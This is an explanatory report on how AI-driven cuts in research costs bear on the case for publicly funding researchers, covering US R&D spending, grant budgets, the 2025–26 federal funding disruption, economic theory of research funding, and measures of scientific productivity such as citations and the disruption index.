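# How AI productivity gains affect the case for paying and funding researchers

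## How research is paid for and what cheaper research could change

Governments, universities and companies pay researchers to find out things nobody yet knows. In universities, the largest share of that money pays for people's time. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write, code, search and reason when instructed. They now do some of researchers' drafting, programming, literature searches and data analysis, and some proofs in mathematics. This has made many research tasks cheaper, and funders have to decide what to do with the savings.

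Some people in the AI industry expect the change to be enormous. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of such claims but agrees with their direction. Even if the forecasts are far too high, the case for paying researchers comes into question, because a modest fall in the cost of research changes what a fixed budget can buy.

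### Who does research and who pays

American organizations carried out $937 billion of research and development (R&D) in 2023 and an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Two thirds of the 2023 total, $625 billion, went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes. Another $174 billion went to applied research, and $138 billion went to basic research, which is done with no particular application in mind.

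Firms performed 77% of American R&D in 2024 and funded 75% of it, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). A firm that pays staff to improve its own product can judge whether cheaper research calls for more staff or fewer. Public funders have a harder problem, because they mostly pay for work that benefits others. Their share is largest in basic research, where the federal government provided 40% of the funding in 2024 and firms 34%.

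The National Science Board estimates that China overtook the United States in R&D spending in 2024, with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion on an internationally comparable measure. The American figure is 3.4% of national income, compared with 2.7% in China and 2.1% across the European Union.

Outside firms, researchers work mainly at universities and public institutes. Universities spent $117.7 billion on research in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government supplied 55% of that, and the universities themselves put in $30.2 billion, about a quarter. States, firms and charities each added 5 or 6%. The public institutes include 41 research centers that outside organizations run for the government, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory. These centers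 spent $31.8 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it federal money, according to the same agency's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

The federal government pays for 71% of university research in physics and about 8% in the humanities. Fields also differ greatly in how much they spend. Health sciences spent $38.5 billion, while mathematics and statistics, which need little beyond people and computers, spent $1.2 billion, or 1% of the total. So a tool that made every mathematician twice as fast would barely change national research spending.

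Public money reaches researchers by several routes. With a project grant, a researcher proposes a specific project, reviewers rank the proposals, and an agency funds the best for a few years. The two best-known American agencies that award these grants are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for medicine and biology, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), for most other sciences. With a block grant, a government gives a university a lump sum for research and lets the university divide it. Britain and much of Europe use both project and block grants. Stipends pay students and recent graduates directly. According to the National Science Board, federal agencies support 14% of the nearly 600,000 full-time American graduate students in science, engineering and health.

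### What a research budget buys

Grants vary too much for any one to be representative, but official statistics show the average. The table scales national totals for fiscal 2024 to a budget of $1 million, using the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

| Type of cost | US universities, FY 2024 | Per $1 million |
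|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | $51.5 billion | $438,000 |
| Overheads | $26.2 billion | $223,000 |
| Other direct costs, such as supplies and travel | $25.5 billion | $217,000 |
| Payments to partner institutions | $10.5 billion | $89,000 |
| Equipment | $3.6 billion | $31,000 |
| Software | $0.25 billion | $2,000 |

Overheads are the costs of running a university, such as maintaining laboratories, processing data and complying with patient safety rules, according to the university association AAU. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* shows that about $7.1 billion of the universities' own $30.2 billion went to overheads that sponsors did not cover.

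Salaries make up 44% of the budget. Their share has stayed between 42 and 45% every year since 2010, while the total budget nearly doubled. The true share is somewhat higher because partner institutions also spend part of their money on staff. Excluding payments to partners, it is 48%. The survey also counts only research that an outside sponsor pays for or that a university accounts for separately, so it misses the time professors spend on research as an ordinary part of their job.

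Pay rises steeply with seniority. NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026) sets the federal stipend for a doctoral student in the health sciences at $29,364 a year for fiscal 2026. A new postdoc, a researcher with a doctorate in a temporary post, gets $63,480, and this rises to $77,076 after seven years. Universities often add to these sums.

The standard source for professors' salaries is the American Association of University Professors' survey, *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026), which puts the average full professor's salary at $150,245 for women and $172,101 for men. Doctoral universities pay full professors more, an average of $181,273 in 2024–25, according to The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Salaries Show Modest Gains but Remain Below Prepandemic Levels*. These figures cover the academic year and exclude summer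 pay. Average faculty salaries across all ranks remain about 9.5% below their 2019 level after inflation, a decline that began before LLMs were very useful.

These numbers give a rough idea of who lives on the $438,000. Take an invented laboratory:

- The professor draws an academic-year salary from the university and charges two summer months to the grant, about $40,000.
- Two new postdocs, with the $12,400 each that NIH allows for health insurance and other expenses, cost about $152,000.
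- Three graduate assistants, at the most NIH will pay for each ($63,480, which has to cover tuition and benefits as well as wages), cost about $190,000.

That leaves about $56,000 for a part-time technician and the professor's benefits. On these assumptions, trainees account for nearly four fifths of the salary line and the professor for about a tenth. The professor's share would be larger at a medical school where professors raise most of their salaries from grants. NIH's *Notice of Fiscal Policies in Effect for FY 2026* (2026) allows grants to pay salaries at a rate of up to $228,000 a year. But in many laboratories "fewer research salaries" would mainly mean fewer students and postdocs, the people from whom universities later choose their professors.

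The makeup of a research budget also limits how much cheaper a result can get. If LLMs halved the staff time behind a piece of research and changed nothing else, work that used to cost $1 million would cost $781,000, about 22% less, because overheads, supplies and equipment would cost the same as before.

### What a cheaper result should change

Three distinctions from economics help to state the problem.

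The average cost of a result is total spending divided by the number of results, and the marginal cost is the cost of one more. A laboratory that gets ten results from $1 million has an average cost of $100,000, but if the eleventh needs a new microscope, its marginal cost may be $300,000. Average and marginal value can differ in the same way. Funders are always deciding about the next grant, which in a crowded field may add very little even if past research was very valuable on average.

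The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity wanted when the price falls by 1%. If gene sequencing gets 1% cheaper and laboratories order 2% more of it, the elasticity is 2.

A tool is a substitute for researchers' work if it replaces that work, and a complement if it makes the work more valuable. Transcription software, for example, is a substitute for the assistant who used to type up interviews, while software that proposes a thousand candidate drugs complements the work of a chemist who can test them. The same tool can easily be both within one workplace.

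Suppose a research result that used to cost $100,000 now costs $50,000. Should society fund more results, pay fewer researchers to produce the same number, or spend the money on something else?

Suppose a funder was buying 100 results a year for $10 million. If the elasticity is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number wanted by two raised to the power of the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Results wanted | Total spending |
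|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $5.0 million |
| 0.5 | 141 | $7.1 million |
| 1 | 200 | $10.0 million |
| 1.5 | 283 | $14.1 million |

Cheaper research shrinks the research budget if the elasticity of demand for research is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of zero, the funder pays to solve a fixed list of problems and keeps the savings.

The table leaves a lot out. Demand for theorems can't be looked up like demand for bread, since the main buyer is a government spending on the public's behalf. What a funder buys when prices fall depends on budgets and politics, but what it should buy depends on how much the 101st result is worth to society compared with the best other use of $50,000, which might be a replication of an earlier result, a shared instrument, or something outside science. The table also counts all results as equal, though 200 papers may not contain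 twice as much knowledge as 100.

Total research spending also doesn't determine what happens to salaries. A research budget can grow while spending on salaries shrinks if the new tools mostly substitute for researchers, and the reverse can happen if the tools mostly complement them.

### The US funding disruption of 2025 and 2026

In American data on research jobs, any effect of AI is mixed with the much more visible effect of federal funding cuts. In early 2025 the new Trump administration began to cancel and withhold research money. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) lists the main events: agencies terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in NIH and NSF grants, affecting about 3,800 projects; the success rate for applicants to the National Cancer Institute fell from roughly one in ten to one in twenty-five; and NIH proposed to cap the overheads it pays at 15%, a plan federal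 courts have blocked. The administration also asked for cuts of 39% to NIH and 55% to NSF for fiscal 2026.

Congress rejected the NIH cut and gave the agency $47.5 billion, 1% more than the year before, according to NIH. Yet the number of grants kept falling. *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026) reports, using figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges, that NIH awarded 64,000 grants in fiscal 2024, 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026, even though it committed all of its money in both later years.

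Part of the explanation is that NIH has changed how it pays for grants. A five-year grant at $500,000 a year used to take $500,000 from the first year's budget. When NIH pays the full amount up front, the same grant takes $2.5 million from that budget, which leaves less for other grants. Congress has since barred NIH from committing more money this way in 2026 than it did in 2025.

NSF fell further behind on awarding grants. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September 2026, two weeks before the end of the fiscal year, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that.

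The best evidence on how young scientists reacted to the cuts comes from a survey by Azoulay and colleagues, who were already studying how biomedical laboratories are run when the cuts began. In March 2025 they wrote to 13,240 doctoral students and postdocs and got complete answers from 916, in 770 laboratories. They asked respondents how likely they were to stay in academia and in the United States, and how satisfied they were with having pursued a doctorate, both "now" and "six months ago". The share likely to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, and the share likely to stay in the country fell from 93% to 72%. The share at least neutral about having pursued a doctorate fell from 92% to 76%.

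The exact numbers warrant caution. The response rate was low (the researchers put it at 8.3%, but 916 out of the full list is nearer 7%), and worried people may have been more likely to respond. People may also remember the past as better than it was. The researchers found no sign of this among 262 respondents they had interviewed before the end of 2024, but those earlier interviews covered only satisfaction with the doctorate, not the plan to stay in academia. The survey also measured intentions rather than departures, and Sadun acknowledges in Harvard University's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) that people don't always do what they tell a survey they will do.

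The survey had no question about fear of AI, so it cannot rule out such fear as a partial cause of the fall. But AI is a poor explanation for a sudden wish to leave the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are. Agarwal also notes in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* that foreign researchers' plans to stay fell more than those of Americans. The visa revocations and grant freezes explain that pattern much better.

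The same caution applies to figures on jobs and doctoral places. Agarwal attributes a 15% decline in doctoral admissions at major American research universities to uncertainty over federal funding. Because LLMs spread over the same months, the decline could easily be mistaken for LLMs replacing students.

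## Why society pays researchers

The spending that the Trump administration tried to cut goes back to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, published in 1945. In it, Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, argued that the government should keep funding science in peacetime. According to the Cato Institute (2020), which opposes public science funding, he did so because he feared losing the many scientists he had recruited.

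Economists worked out a more careful argument around 1960. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, both at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, asked whether a free market would pay for enough research. They concluded that it would not, and most later arguments for public funding build on theirs. To get from there to paying researchers with public money takes five premises:

1. Research benefits people who did not pay for it.
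2. Those who do pay cannot capture enough of the benefit.
3. Private spending on research therefore falls short of what would be best for society.
4. Public money adds research instead of displacing private research.
5. Researchers' time is the input that a funder has to buy.

Critics have attacked all five.

### Benefits to people who did not pay

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats research as the production of information. Unlike most goods, information can be used without being used up, and it costs very little to pass on. Once a result exists, society does best if everyone who can use it gets it for no more than the cost of sending it. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that reach people who did not pay for them.

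Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Every manufacturer that uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits from the tests. So does a second inventor who hears of the result and tries chemically related metals, and so do the people who use whatever that inventor finds.

Toivanen (2026) argues in *Public Funding of Universities* that a country has reason to fund research even if results are free to all. The case for letting others pay is strongest for a small country, which would hardly slow the world's science by giving up research altogether. Toivanen replies that published results are useful only to people who can understand them, and economists call this ability absorptive capacity. A country with no researchers at the forefront of quantum computing can't judge the latest work on it or teach it to students.

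This is a good reason to keep some researchers in every field that matters to a country, but it doesn't establish how many. It also depends on Toivanen's claim that only people who attempt frontier research can follow it, which is plausible, but Toivanen argues for it without measuring it.

Atkinson (2026), in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5*, makes the related complaint that American policy favors basic science over engineering and applied research, and argues that federal money should directly benefit firms in the United States. But the more reliably a project benefits particular firms, the more likely those firms are to pay for it themselves.

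### Why the payer cannot capture the benefit

Information is harder to sell than a good like bread, because buyers can't tell what it's worth before seeing it, and once they have seen it, they have it for free. Any customer can also pass it on to the others. Arrow adds that employees take what they know to their next job, and that using information in a product usually reveals at least part of it.

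Patents help only somewhat. To fully reward the discoverer of the heat-resistant metal, the law would have to trace every later invention that owed something to the tests, and Arrow thought such laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". Levin, Klevorick and colleagues point out in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* that competitors can get around many patents, and that other patents give little protection because their owners must meet strict legal standards of proof.

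The problem is worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for more research. Risk also makes it worse. No insurer will cover a failed research project, because coverage would give researchers less reason to succeed, and only large companies can spread the risk over many projects.

One could reply that the law should let people own more of what they discover. Nelson's 1959 paper on basic research assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature. Nelson (2006) admits in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* that this was wrong. American courts accepted a patent on purified adrenaline about a century ago, reasoning that adrenaline never occurs pure in nature, and later patents cover isolated genes and proteins. So firms can own some basic science, and may be willing to pay for it.

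Nelson still opposes ownership of basic findings. In his view, technologies improve fastest when many people try competing ideas, and the owner of a basic finding can decide who gets to try. He says some owners have used this power to keep rival researchers out. Arrow had seen that, in general, the better a firm succeeds in charging for information, the fewer people use it. Stronger patents would bring in more private money but waste some of the benefit.

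### Whether private spending falls short

Firms pay for three quarters of American R&D, which is surprising because markets supposedly neglect it. The essay *R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much* raises this puzzle using older figures of $463 billion a year in private spending and $138 billion in public spending. It considers whether the public money might be just enough to make up for this neglect, and concludes that the data don't support this.

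Firms spend mostly on development, which yields products they can sell, and fund only a third of basic research. This explains much of the puzzle, because a firm can spend a great deal and still turn down projects that would be good for society.

Suppose a research result costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $1 million to society, but a firm could capture only $60,000 of that value. The firm won't fund it. If the cost falls to $50,000, the firm will, and no public money is needed. But if the firm could capture only $5,000, the project would still need public funding at the lower cost. As research gets cheaper, some projects stop needing public money, starting with the most commercial ones.

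Private firms can also do too much research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, list the ways this could happen. A new product may mostly take customers from an old one, several firms may duplicate each other's work, and finding an easy idea today can leave harder ones for later. If five companies race to patent nearly the same drug, society pays for five research programs and gets little more than the benefit of one drug. Theory can't determine whether this waste outweighs the spillovers, because that depends on the size of the returns.

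### Whether public money displaces private research

*A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the claims of Terence Kealey, a British critic of public science funding. Kealey argues that countries spend more on research as they get richer, but that the spending doesn't make them richer. He also argues that when governments pay for more civilian research, private funders pay for less. He even claims that the private cuts exceed the added public money, so total research falls.

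Displacement could happen in several ways. A grant may pay for work that a firm would have done anyway. Public research may help competitors enter a firm's market, which makes the firm's own research less profitable. And if the supply of researchers is limited, extra money may raise their pay instead of the amount of research.

The best test comes from medicine. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines how NIH funding affects patenting by drug and biotechnology firms. Simply comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones could mislead, because NIH may give more money to fields that are already promising.

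Instead they used NIH's funding cutoff. Review committees score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is about as good as one just below it, so which one gets funded is close to luck. The researchers divided NIH's work into areas, each combining a disease, a scientific approach and a year. Some areas happened to have more applications just above the cutoff than expected, and so received extra money. The researchers looked at whether firms later took out more patents in those areas.

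The estimate covers all private patents in related areas, including those that did not build on NIH-funded work. Each extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more private patents, or one for every $3.7 million. The total would not have risen if public money had only replaced private effort. Half of the patents resulting from NIH money were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so the spillovers are real and hard to predict.

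In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, Ouellette (2018) reviewed an earlier version and stressed its finding of no measurable displacement. That finding is strong evidence against Kealey's claim as a general law, but it doesn't show that displacement is absent everywhere. Medicine has unusually close ties between universities and firms, and the result could be different in fields like engineering, where firms might do more of the same work themselves.

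### Why science pays a salary and rewards discovery besides

A government that wants more research could pay for results and leave researchers to manage their own time. If it pays for their time instead, it will pay some people who find nothing.

Arrow replies that payment by results would put too much risk on the researcher. He compares research to professional services, in which the client pays for someone's best judgment rather than a specific result. A patient pays the doctor even if the treatment fails. The funder still has some control, because a researcher with a poor record will find it harder to get the next contract.

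*Toward a New Economics of Science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) extends this reasoning to explain how scientific careers work. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) restates the argument as follows.

A discovery depends on both effort and luck, and an employer can observe neither. If a researcher finds nothing in three years, the problem may have been too hard, or the researcher may have been lazy. A flat salary pays lazy and hard-working researchers the same, while paying only for success leaves a hard-working but unlucky researcher with nothing. Researchers can't solve this by borrowing through the bad years, because lenders know that a researcher living on a loan could slack off too.

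Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of making a discovery each year and needs to earn $80,000 a year on average. If the funder pays only for discoveries, the reward for each has to be $800,000, and the researcher has a 59% chance of earning nothing for five years. Few people without family money would take that job. A salary of $60,000 plus $200,000 for each discovery costs the funder the same on average, but it lets the researcher pay the rent and still gives them a good reason to work hard.

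Science uses a similar mix, except that much of the reward is not money. The first person to publish a discovery gets the credit, which leads to promotions, grants, prizes and the respect of colleagues. Dasgupta and David call this the rule of priority. The runner-up usually gets no reward, because once a result is public it is hard to tell whether they found it independently or copied it.

The rule also gets researchers to publish their results, because they can claim credit for a discovery only by making it public. Rewarding researchers for sharing information lets science avoid the conflict that patents create between paying for information and letting people use it.

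Rewarding whoever makes a discovery first has drawbacks. Researchers care a great deal about who makes it, even though society doesn't, so they may rush to be first or hide partial results from rivals. A reward for success alone also does little for someone who tries something difficult and fails, which is one more reason to pay a salary as well.

Dasgupta and David concluded that these arrangements can't divide research effort in the best possible way, but do serve the long-run growth of scientific knowledge well, within the resources society provides. They also warned that the system may be more vulnerable to funding cuts than people think. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Toward a new economics of science*, they worried that even small changes, such as training fewer doctoral students, could do unexpected damage. They made this judgment in 1994, with little data on how science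 responds to cuts.

Public funding of universities similarly has two parts, which Toivanen distinguishes as base funding, such as block grants, and competitive grants. Base funding lets people work on slow and uncertain problems, and without it there would be hardly anyone to apply for competitive grants. Competitive grants direct money to promising projects and give professors with permanent jobs a reason to keep doing research.

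### How large the returns are

How much this matters depends on how much research is worth. Economists have estimated its social return, the benefit to everyone compared with the cost, in several ways. Some add up the costs and benefits of a single technology, but they tend to choose successful ones. Others compare the productivity of firms or industries with the research done by their neighbors, but this method misses benefits that arrive decades later or in distant fields.

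Jones and Summers avoid both problems by looking at the whole economy at once. Imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on exactly as before. It saves a year's research spending, but reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit-cost ratio of research is then

(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less a benefit is worth for each year one has to wait for it), x is research spending per person and y is income per person.

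In the United States, income grows about 1.8% a year (g), and research spending is about 2.7% of income (x/y). At a discount rate (r) of 5%, being 1.8% richer in every future year is worth 1.8/5 today, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing that 36% by the 2.7% spent on research gives 13.3, so a dollar of research brings about $13 of benefits.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 of research |
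|---|---|
| Baseline, discount rate of 5% | $13.3 |
| Discount rate of 1% | $66.7 |
| Discount rate of 10% | $6.7 |
| Benefits begin after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Cost also includes the extra buildings and machines per worker | $4.0 |

A delay of 20 years is far too long for most product development but about right for basic research. The last row matters because many ideas are useless until someone builds them into equipment. For example, a better chip design has no benefit until a factory makes the chip. The baseline may also be too low, because national income largely leaves out the value of longer and healthier lives and may understate improvements in products, and the calculation excludes benefits to other countries.

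The calculation's weakest assumption is that growth would stop without research. Growth also comes from workers learning on the job and from useful ideas people have outside any research budget. If research causes only half of growth, the ratio falls to 6.7. Still, on the baseline numbers, research would break even if it caused just 7.5% of growth. The calculation also includes failed projects, duplicated work and customers taken from rivals, so it largely answers the worry that society does too much research.

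The $13 return in Jones and Summers is an average, because they compare all research with none. The next dollar could return much less if new ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose the country doubled research spending from 2.7% to 5.4% of income and growth rose only from 1.8% to 1.9%. The average return would still be about $7 per dollar, but the extra spending would cost 2.7% of a year's income and bring benefits worth 2%, a return of 74 cents on the dollar.

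The average also covers every kind of research, most of which is product development by firms, so the return on a university salary could be higher or lower.

Arrow wrote that, in principle, society should fund research until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere. In practice, he thought the most one could hope for was to estimate future returns from past ones and adjust spending accordingly.

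The NIH study comes closer to what a funder needs because it measures the effect of additional money. But it measures that effect in patents, which are an output of research, not a benefit in themselves. Ouellette notes that estimates of the social return based on those patents could be too low, for example if a drug is worth more to patients than to the company that sells it, or too high, if firms cite papers that did not really influence them.

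In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens study how public research affects the whole American economy. In related work, which the National Science Board cites in its case for early-stage research, they use "appropriations shocks", changes in congressional research funding that were not a response to the state of the economy. This matters because governments may spend more on research in good times, and growth that led to the spending would then look like its result. They conclude that reducing the deficit by cutting nondefense research could hurt productivity and growth more than past rounds of deficit reduction did. This is the most direct evidence on the choice Congress faced in 2026, though an agency can't use a national estimate to decide which grants to drop.

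### What else a salary buys

None of these estimates separates the value of discoveries from the value of having researchers around. A research salary usually buys several other things:

- Teaching and training. Professors teach students, most of whom will work outside universities, and research projects train the next researchers. Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident". Barba Navaretti and colleagues see the luck in the steady wage that teaching gives a researcher, whatever happens in the laboratory. Toivanen thinks modern universities combine the two by design.
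- The ability to understand and use other people's results. On Toivanen's argument, even research that is unlikely to advance a field can be worth paying for if it keeps the people who do it able to recognize important work and explain it to others.
- Expert advice. Much of what researchers know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by experience and can't fully write it down. Barba Navaretti and colleagues note that it passes from person to person through demonstration, instruction and consulting, often at considerable cost.
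- A reserve of skill for emergencies. In 1941 the United States could start a vast program of military research quickly because people who knew enough physics and engineering already existed. Training them from scratch would have taken years.

A skeptic could say that a government should buy these things separately, by hiring teachers, paying consultants for advice and keeping a list of experts for emergencies. This would be cheaper if people could stay expert without doing research. Toivanen doubts that they can, but acknowledges that many countries run research institutes that do little teaching, so research and teaching can be separated. The case for combining them is probably strongest in advanced courses and fast-moving fields, and weakest in introductory teaching, where the material changes slowly.

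### Which reasons depend on costly human time

Some of these reasons for paying researchers would hold even if research took hardly any human work. Others would not.

| Premise or purpose | Does it depend on research being expensive in human time? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research benefits people who did not pay | No | Others can use a result whether it took ten years or an hour |
| The payer cannot capture enough of the benefit | No | Information is hard to sell whatever it cost to produce |
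| Private spending falls short | Partly | At a lower cost, firms will pay for some projects they used to turn down |
| Public money does not displace private research | Partly | Competition for scarce researchers eases, but grants may pay for more work that firms would now do themselves |
| Researchers' time is the input to buy | Yes | If research needs less of their time, the same result requires less salary |
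| A salary protects researchers from risk | Partly | Losing a week on a failed idea is easier to bear than losing five years |
| Teaching and training | Partly | Students outside research still need teachers, but the number of new researchers to train depends on how much work there is for them |
| Understanding and using others' results | No | Someone has to judge a result however little it cost |
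| Expert advice | No | Clients pay for experience and judgment, which published results only partly contain |
| A reserve of skill for emergencies | No | It depends on how long people take to train and whether an emergency would require them |

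## How scientific productivity is measured

Funders, universities and economists can't count knowledge directly, so they count things that usually come with it, such as papers, citations and patents, and divide them by the number of researchers or the money spent. Any claim that AI has made science more productive depends on one of these measures, most of which were developed when writing a paper took months.

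Mara, an invented biologist, has published four papers.

| Paper | Authors | Citations | Average citations in the same field and year | Citations divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

### Papers and citations

The simplest measure is the number of papers. Under whole counting, every author gets full credit for a paper. Under fractional counting, the authors share one credit equally. If a researcher has written one paper alone, one with a single coauthor, and two with three coauthors each, her whole count is 4 and her fractional count is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2. Either count shows how active someone is, but neither gives a landmark paper more credit than a trivial one.

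Citations, or mentions in the reference lists of later papers, are a rough way to tell the two apart. Mara has 45. Raw totals favor older papers, which have had more time to be cited, and fields where people cite a lot. Analysts correct for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a score of 1 is the world average. Mara's four scores total 5.0, with a mean of 1.25. *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018) explains that the total, unlike the mean, depends on how much someone publishes.

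Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue that this correction works only with fractional counting. Suppose a field has just two papers, one by a single author with 2 citations and one by four authors with 6. Dividing by the average of 4 citations gives the papers scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The average score for researchers in the field should be 1, but whole counting, which gives every author full credit for a paper, puts it at 1.3. Fractional counting weights each author by their share of the paper and gives the correct average of 1.

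The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, sums up a researcher's career in one number. It is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Mara's is 3, because three of her papers have at least three citations each but she doesn't have four with at least four. If paper A had 30,000 citations, her h-index would still be 3. The h-index also doesn't adjust for differences between fields, and it can't fall if a researcher stops working.

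All citation-based measures have a deeper problem. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that researchers cite for many reasons, including to persuade, and that no single number can summarize those reasons. They add that scientists and managers still use the h-index, although specialists have long criticized it.

### Measures of novelty

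Citations take years to arrive, so some analysts look for signs of novelty in the paper itself. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) uses two such measures.

One measure of novelty gives a paper a high score if its reference list includes journals that other papers rarely cite together. Suppose Mara's paper C cites a journal of cell biology and a journal of fluid mechanics. If the two journals would appear together in 1,000 reference lists by chance but actually do so in 20, the pair occurs at 2% of the expected rate. Ding and colleagues count a paper as novel if it ranks in the top 10% of its field on this kind of score.

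Under the other measure, a paper is novel if its title or abstract contains a noun phrase that had never appeared before and that at least one later paper reuses. If paper A introduced a name for a cell structure and later papers reused it, Mara has one novel paper on each measure.

Ding and colleagues compared about 700,000 papers that used AI methods with 430,000 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024. The last column of the table adjusts for field, year, number of authors and other differences. Many figures are well above 10% because the researchers set the cutoffs using all papers, and the papers in their sample did better than most.

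| Outcome | Papers without AI | Papers with AI | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for unusual combinations | 9.6% | 21.8% | +16.1 points |
| Coined a phrase that others reused | 22.4% | 20.6% | +5.0 points |
| Top 10% for citations after 3 years | 28.3% | 32.2% | +8.9 points |
| Top 10% for citations after 10 years | 26.1% | 30.2% | +9.6 points |

The researchers conclude, with qualifications, that AI does advance science. The largest difference, in how often papers cite unusual combinations of journals, is also the least convincing. A paper that applies image-recognition software to cells has to cite both computer science and biology, whether or not it finds anything. The researchers concede that this effect may be largely mechanical for papers that use AI as a ready-made tool. Those papers also scored lowest on new phrases, at 17.9%, compared with 23.4% for papers that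 adapted an AI model to a problem in their field.

Before the adjustments, papers that used AI were slightly less likely to coin a new phrase, so that result depends on the adjustments. The citation results are harder to explain away, but they may reflect AI spreading first among well-funded teams or in popular subjects. The study also can't detect researchers who used an LLM only to write or to think up ideas, which is the use that makes papers easy to produce.

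### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, tries to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017, and others soon applied it to papers. The idea is that when a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors cite it without citing them. The formula is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that completely displaces it.

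Suppose 30 papers cite Mara's paper A. Of these, 18 cite none of A's references and 12 cite at least one. Another 30 papers cite A's references but not A. A's CD index is then (18 − 12) / (18 + 12 + 30) = 0.10, which means A is slightly disruptive.

A paper can score well on the disruption index with very little influence. Larrègue and Gingras give the example of a paper that scores 0.33 based on only three later papers, two that cite it without citing its references and one that cites both. They were responding to a 2026 article in Science that used the index to argue that older scientists do less disruptive work, and linked this to the end of mandatory retirement in the United States. In that article's own data, Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, while China had 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index reflects local citing habits,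 such as citing national work in place of well-known Western papers.

Patents have a similar problem. According to *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026), the standard calculation, which uses only American citation data, distorts the comparison between countries by making American inventors look much less disruptive than Japanese or South Korean ones.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

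In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become far less disruptive since the middle of the 20th century, based on an analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In the social sciences, for instance, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010. The finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

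Critics raised two main objections, the first about missing data. If the reference list of Mara's paper A were missing from a database, no later paper could count toward B or R. All 30 citing papers would count toward F, and A's score would rise from 0.10 to 30/30 = 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this had happened on a large scale. The original data included about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the charting software had left them out of the graphs of the score distribution, but they still counted toward the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost vanished, and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references and a score of 1, and 93 did have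 references. Such entries make up a larger share of the older records, which makes old science look more disruptive than it was.

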